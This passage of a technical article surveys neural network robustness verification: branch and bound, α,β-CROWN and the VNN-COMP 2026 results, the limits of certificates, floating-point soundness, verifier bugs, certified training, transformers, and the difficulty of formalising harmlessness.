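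Later researchers found other ways past the limit. Some methods enclose several ReLUs jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) treats one neuron at a time but uses a tighter shape than the triangle. In tests on ERAN's networks, the fast version of its method proved robustness in more cases than the best possible method under the limit.

### Branch and bound

Combining these bounds with branch and bound, which Salman and colleagues had suggested as a future direction, became the dominant approach. If the bounds are too loose to prove a property, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It can divide the input region or split an uncertain ReLU into its positive and negative states. The property holds if the verifier proves it in every case. Splitting on ReLUs makes the method complete for ReLU networks, since fixing every ReLU's state leaves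 nothing to approximate.

One split is enough for the toy example. If y1 is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged and y2 − y1 equals 2 − ε2 + ε3, which is never below 0. If y1 is negative, the ReLU sets it to 0, and y2 is at least 1. Branch and bound keeps the two cases separate until each is settled, whereas AI2 with a single zonotope would join them again. The number of cases can double with every split.

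The leading verifier of this type is α,β-CROWN, by Huan Zhang's group and others. The α is the slope of the line that bounds a ReLU from below. Any line y = αx with α between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound. DeepPoly sets α to either 0 or 1, while α,β-CROWN adjusts it for each neuron to tighten the final result. The β part incorporates the conditions from each split into the bounds.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare it with 12 other tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The regular track had 24 sets of problems, each worth up to 100 points, for a maximum of 2,400. A tool earned points for each property it proved or refuted with a counterexample, and lost 15 times as many for a wrong answer.

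| Place | Verifier | Score | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | linear bounds with branch and bound |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | several methods, including zonotopes, with branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | zonotopes with branch and bound |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | logical search combined with abstraction |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | zonotopes with splitting |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | an attack, then CROWN-type bounds without splitting |

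Developers at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It scored within 3% of the winner, ahead of tools that other teams had been developing for years.

PyRAT's makers describe it as based on abstract interpretation, so its approach is the closest to AI2's among the leaders. CORA also relies on zonotopes, but it existed by 2015 as a tool for analysing control systems, so it did not take them from AI2. ERAN did not take part.

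SuperSimple, which its author Konstantin Kaulen entered as a deliberately basic baseline, gives a rough idea of how much the splitting adds. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The two were much closer on counterexamples, with 1,007 for SuperSimple and 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Even α,β-CROWN can run out of time on networks that are small by current standards. For one set of problems, the organisers ran it on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 2,994 unanswered.

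## What a robustness certificate guarantees

A certificate guarantees that a particular network gives the same label to every input in a particular region, provided that the network's arithmetic behaves as the verifier assumes and the verifier's code has no bugs. How much safety this provides depends first on the region, and some of the regions in *AI2* were very thin.

### One line out of a box

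Gehr and colleagues used AI2 to compare three defences, or ways of training a network to resist attacks. Two of them, GSS and Ensemble, add a penalty based on the fast gradient sign method to the quantity that training minimises. The third, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, trains the network against a stronger attack that takes many small steps, recomputing its direction after each.

For each of 20 random MNIST images, Gehr and colleagues computed an attack direction and searched for the largest multiple of it that AI2 could prove harmless. This multiple averaged 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.031 for GSS, 0.042 for Ensemble and 0.209 for Madry's training, which had the highest value on all 20 images. AI2 also proved that no multiple up to 0.3 would make the Madry network misclassify the image of a 0 that the undefended network had classified as a 9.

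These proofs cover only the images on one line. The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel up or down by the same amount, so the line runs from the original picture to one corner of the box of images that an L-infinity perturbation of that size allows. In 784 dimensions, the box has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236. An attack that changes direction partway leaves the line, as the multi-step attack in Madry's training does.

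Proving the whole box robust is much harder. Later in 2018, Singh and colleagues used DeepZ on a fully connected network that they had trained against a multi-step attack with ε = 0.3, and proved 95% of the L-infinity properties at ε = 0.04. The two networks have different designs, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the result of 0.209 along a line is clearly weaker than it looks.

### Rotations

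Rotating a digit by a few degrees can turn a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white. An L-infinity region that included the rotated image would have to let every pixel change that much, so it would contain every possible image. But a rotation depends on only one number, the angle, so a verifier can work with a much smaller region.

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first proofs of robustness to rotation with interpolation. They split the range of angles into small pieces, enclosed the images each piece could produce, and ran DeepPoly on each enclosure. Each enclosure gave every pixel its own interval, which loses a lot of information because all the pixels depend on the same angle.

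In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Balunović, Baader and colleagues, including Gehr, kept each pixel's dependence on the angle. Their program, DeepG, bounds each pixel's brightness from below and above by straight lines in the angle φ. In one example, DeepG samples five angles between 0 and 45 degrees and fits the lower line 1.07 − 0.9φ, with φ in radians. This line may exceed the pixel's actual brightness between the samples, so DeepG searches for the worst violation, using a limit on how fast the brightness can change. It finds a violation of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, and lowers the line by the sum of the two. The new line, 0.97 − 0.9φ, is a sound lower bound for every angle in the range.

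| Allowed change | Attack succeeded | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation by up to 30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift by up to 2 pixels each way | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, scaling by 5% and rotation by 5°, with small changes in contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |

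The percentages are of the correctly classified images in a random sample of 100. For the CIFAR-10 rotations, the attack and the proof together settle all but 1.4% of cases. For the combined changes in the third row, 66% remain unsettled. In a summary from NeurIPS (2019), reviewers said the paper appeared to be the first to verify non-trivial combinations of such changes, and they asked for tests on networks trained with transformed images.

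### Are these the right threats?

Failures in practice often come from changes other than faint noise or a clean rotation. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign, and fog can change some pixels by more than a small ε.

One reply is that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. If a change that nobody can see alters the label, there is little reason to trust the network in fog. This is a fair defence of the research, but it makes a certificate only a precondition for deployment, and meeting it is little evidence that the network will work in fog.

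Researchers can choose more realistic regions to certify. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems in the 2026 verification competition that joins an MNIST classifier to a second network, which generates sheared (slanted) versions of a digit. The verifier considers every setting of the generator within a given range. Six tools settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. But the guarantee covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include every real shear.

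Realistic regions can also be tiny. Another set of problems covers the movement of a robot's camera, and its developers give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of how far the camera may move.

### Rounding

AI2's soundness theorem assumes exact real arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a fixed precision and round after nearly every operation, so a network's actual scores can differ slightly from those in the proof. Rounding can also introduce errors into the verifier's own calculations.

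DeepZ accounts for floating-point rounding by storing each coefficient of a zonotope as an interval. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 2, the slope λ is 2/3, which has no exact binary form, so DeepZ stores a floating-point number just below 2/3 and another just above. In later calculations, it rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. It also adds an error term because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions.

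It is unclear whether AI2 was sound in this sense. Gehr and colleagues assume that the basic operations on shapes are sound, and they make no claim about rounding. AI2 used the shapes in Apron, an existing library. Singh and colleagues call Fast-Lin unsound for floating-point arithmetic, and in the DeepPoly paper they say the same of Reluplex, but they don't mention AI2 in either case. It is safest to read AI2's certificates as proofs about an idealised network.

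In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested how much the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic matters, using another type of certifier. This type computes a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can shrink as the picture changes. If the gap is 5 and shrinks by at most 10 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. Murray and two colleagues had formally verified the certifier in earlier work. It calculates exactly, but it assumes that the network also calculates exactly.

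Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, which classify digits, clothing and small photographs. However, these false certificates involved changes of at most about two millionths, measured as the straight-line distance between the images. At the standard bounds, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

The result changed when Murray deliberately altered the digit network's weights. The altered network adds a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and then cancels the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, so 1,000,003.14 becomes 1,000,003.125, and subtracting the million does not restore the lost digits.

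The alteration lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard bound. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those. For the photograph network, the same method produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. Both counts are minimums because the search can miss counterexamples. Rounding therefore seems a minor worry for a network its owner trained in the usual way, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

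Allowing for rounding can also reduce how much a verifier certifies. Murray ran GPUPoly, the graphics-processor version of DeepPoly, on five image networks with 32-bit arithmetic. On four of them, its allowance for rounding was so large that it could certify almost nothing. Murray's method computes a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores, and it verified more than GPUPoly did on four of the five networks.

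### Errors in the verifier

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. A false proof is much harder to notice, because on a difficult problem there may be no known correct answer to compare it with.

Some test problems therefore come with known answers. In the 2026 competition, one set encoded 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks. Another, SoundnessBench, included properties with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so a verifier that reports one of these properties as proven has a bug.

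Ladner and colleagues report 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, the winner. Eight of NeuralSAT's 94 were on SoundnessBench and 86 were on a set of problems about sentences. These totals include counterexamples that were missing or failed the check as well as false proofs, so they don't measure how many certificates were false. The verifier Agate had 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexample files.

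The totals could also be too low. When tools disagreed about a property, the organisers accepted that it was false only if a tool supplied a valid counterexample. A false proof could therefore escape a penalty if no tool found a counterexample. The organisers plan to explore using the known answers to settle such cases in future competitions.

A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof, so that a much smaller program can check it. For branch and bound, the proof would list all the cases and give a reason why each contains no counterexample. If a case comes down to linear inequalities, the reason can be a list of weights. The checker multiplies each inequality by its weight, adds up the results and confirms that the sum is impossible, such as 0 ≥ 1. In 2026, Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who also wrote NeuralSAT, published a paper on generating and checking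 proofs. The competition does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

Murray proved the mathematics of the new method in Rocq, a program for checking proofs. But the certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program without such a proof, so it could still contain mistakes.

### Training networks to be certifiable

Verifiers do much better on networks trained for verification. Gehr helped start this kind of training with DiffAI, a 2018 paper with Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev (ML Anthology, *Gehr, Timon*). Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the scores for single pictures. DiffAI instead sends a whole region through the network as an abstract shape and adjusts the weights to improve the worst scores in the final shape. This is possible because the rules for moving the shape are formulas, so the training program can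 calculate how each weight affects the result.

Training of this kind favours networks that are robust and whose bounds are also tight. It therefore steers away from some networks that would classify well but that the chosen shape handles badly. MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, softens this demand by minimising a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − w) × loss on an attacked picture + w × worst-case loss from box bounds

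Setting w = 0 gives ordinary training against an attack, and setting w = 1 uses only the box bounds. The boxes are needed only during training, and a more precise verifier can certify the finished network.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a network labels correctly.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
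|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A bound of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. Certifying about a third of the CIFAR-10 test pictures at that bound requires accepting a network that mislabels 43% of the test set even without an attack, an error rate few people would tolerate in a car.

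The timeouts also make the comparison between networks uncertain. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it would rise to 74.61% if every picture that timed out were robust. The narrower network could reach at most 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, and only harder to verify.

### Transformer networks

Today's language models pose extra problems for a verifier because their attention layers multiply numbers that all depend on the input, then apply softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Neither operation is affine, so a zonotope can only approximate them.

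*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended zonotopes to cover both operations. The paper comes from Gehr's lab, but he is not an author. Its verifier, DeepT, certified regions with an average radius 28 times that of the best earlier method. DeepT also proved that a network would give a long sequence of words the same label even if an attacker replaced any of them with synonyms. A 20-word text with five choices for each word would have about 95 trillion versions to check. These proofs concern the label a network gives a text, a much simpler output than a written answer.

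The competition's two vision transformers are small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their developers simplified them to make verification easier. The team behind α,β-CROWN set 200 robustness problems with ε = 1/255, after removing those that were easy to prove or refute. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. Another tool, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. That might be a real advance, but a bug could produce the same result, and the α,β-CROWN team warns that these problems may not reveal unsound verifiers.

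Size alone does not always prevent certification. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some allowed only a single pixel to change. Murray notes that certifiers based on the rate of change have reached networks with billions of parameters. For language models, Duong, Thanh Le and Nguyen published ZonoGPT in September 2026, with the subtitle "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models".

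### What would "harmless" mean?

A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. "Label 8 has the highest score" can be written as a short list of inequalities, but there is no agreed formula for "The answer is harmless." Whether an answer is harmful depends on facts that appear nowhere in the network's input or output. For example, the same instructions for taking a drug can help a nurse and endanger someone else. Gehr co-authored DL2 (2019), a system for training and querying networks with logical statements that someone still has to write.

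The competition's sentence problems show how far a provable property can be from the concern that motivated it. Their developers wanted to address chatbots that give harmful medical advice or fail to disclose that they are machines. For the second concern, they took questions asking whether the chatbot is human and generated variants by paraphrasing them and adding typing errors. An existing language model converted each variant into a list of numbers, which the developers shortened to 30 numbers. They drew a box around the variants of each question. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons recognises every point in the box as a question about whether the chatbot is human.

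α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of the sentence problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. A proof means that the classifier will recognise the question for any wording whose numbers fall inside the box. A new paraphrase may fall outside it, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. Nor does it cover the chatbot's reply, which could still be a lie.

One could train a second network to score answers for harm, and then try to prove that a chatbot's answers always score low. Another set of competition problems already has this structure. One network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the two distances roughly agree. If the second network's estimate is wrong, the proof can succeed even though the picture shows the car at the wrong distance. A harm score would have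 the same weakness, and its mistakes would be harder to spot because people often disagree about harm and can't measure it the way they measure distance.
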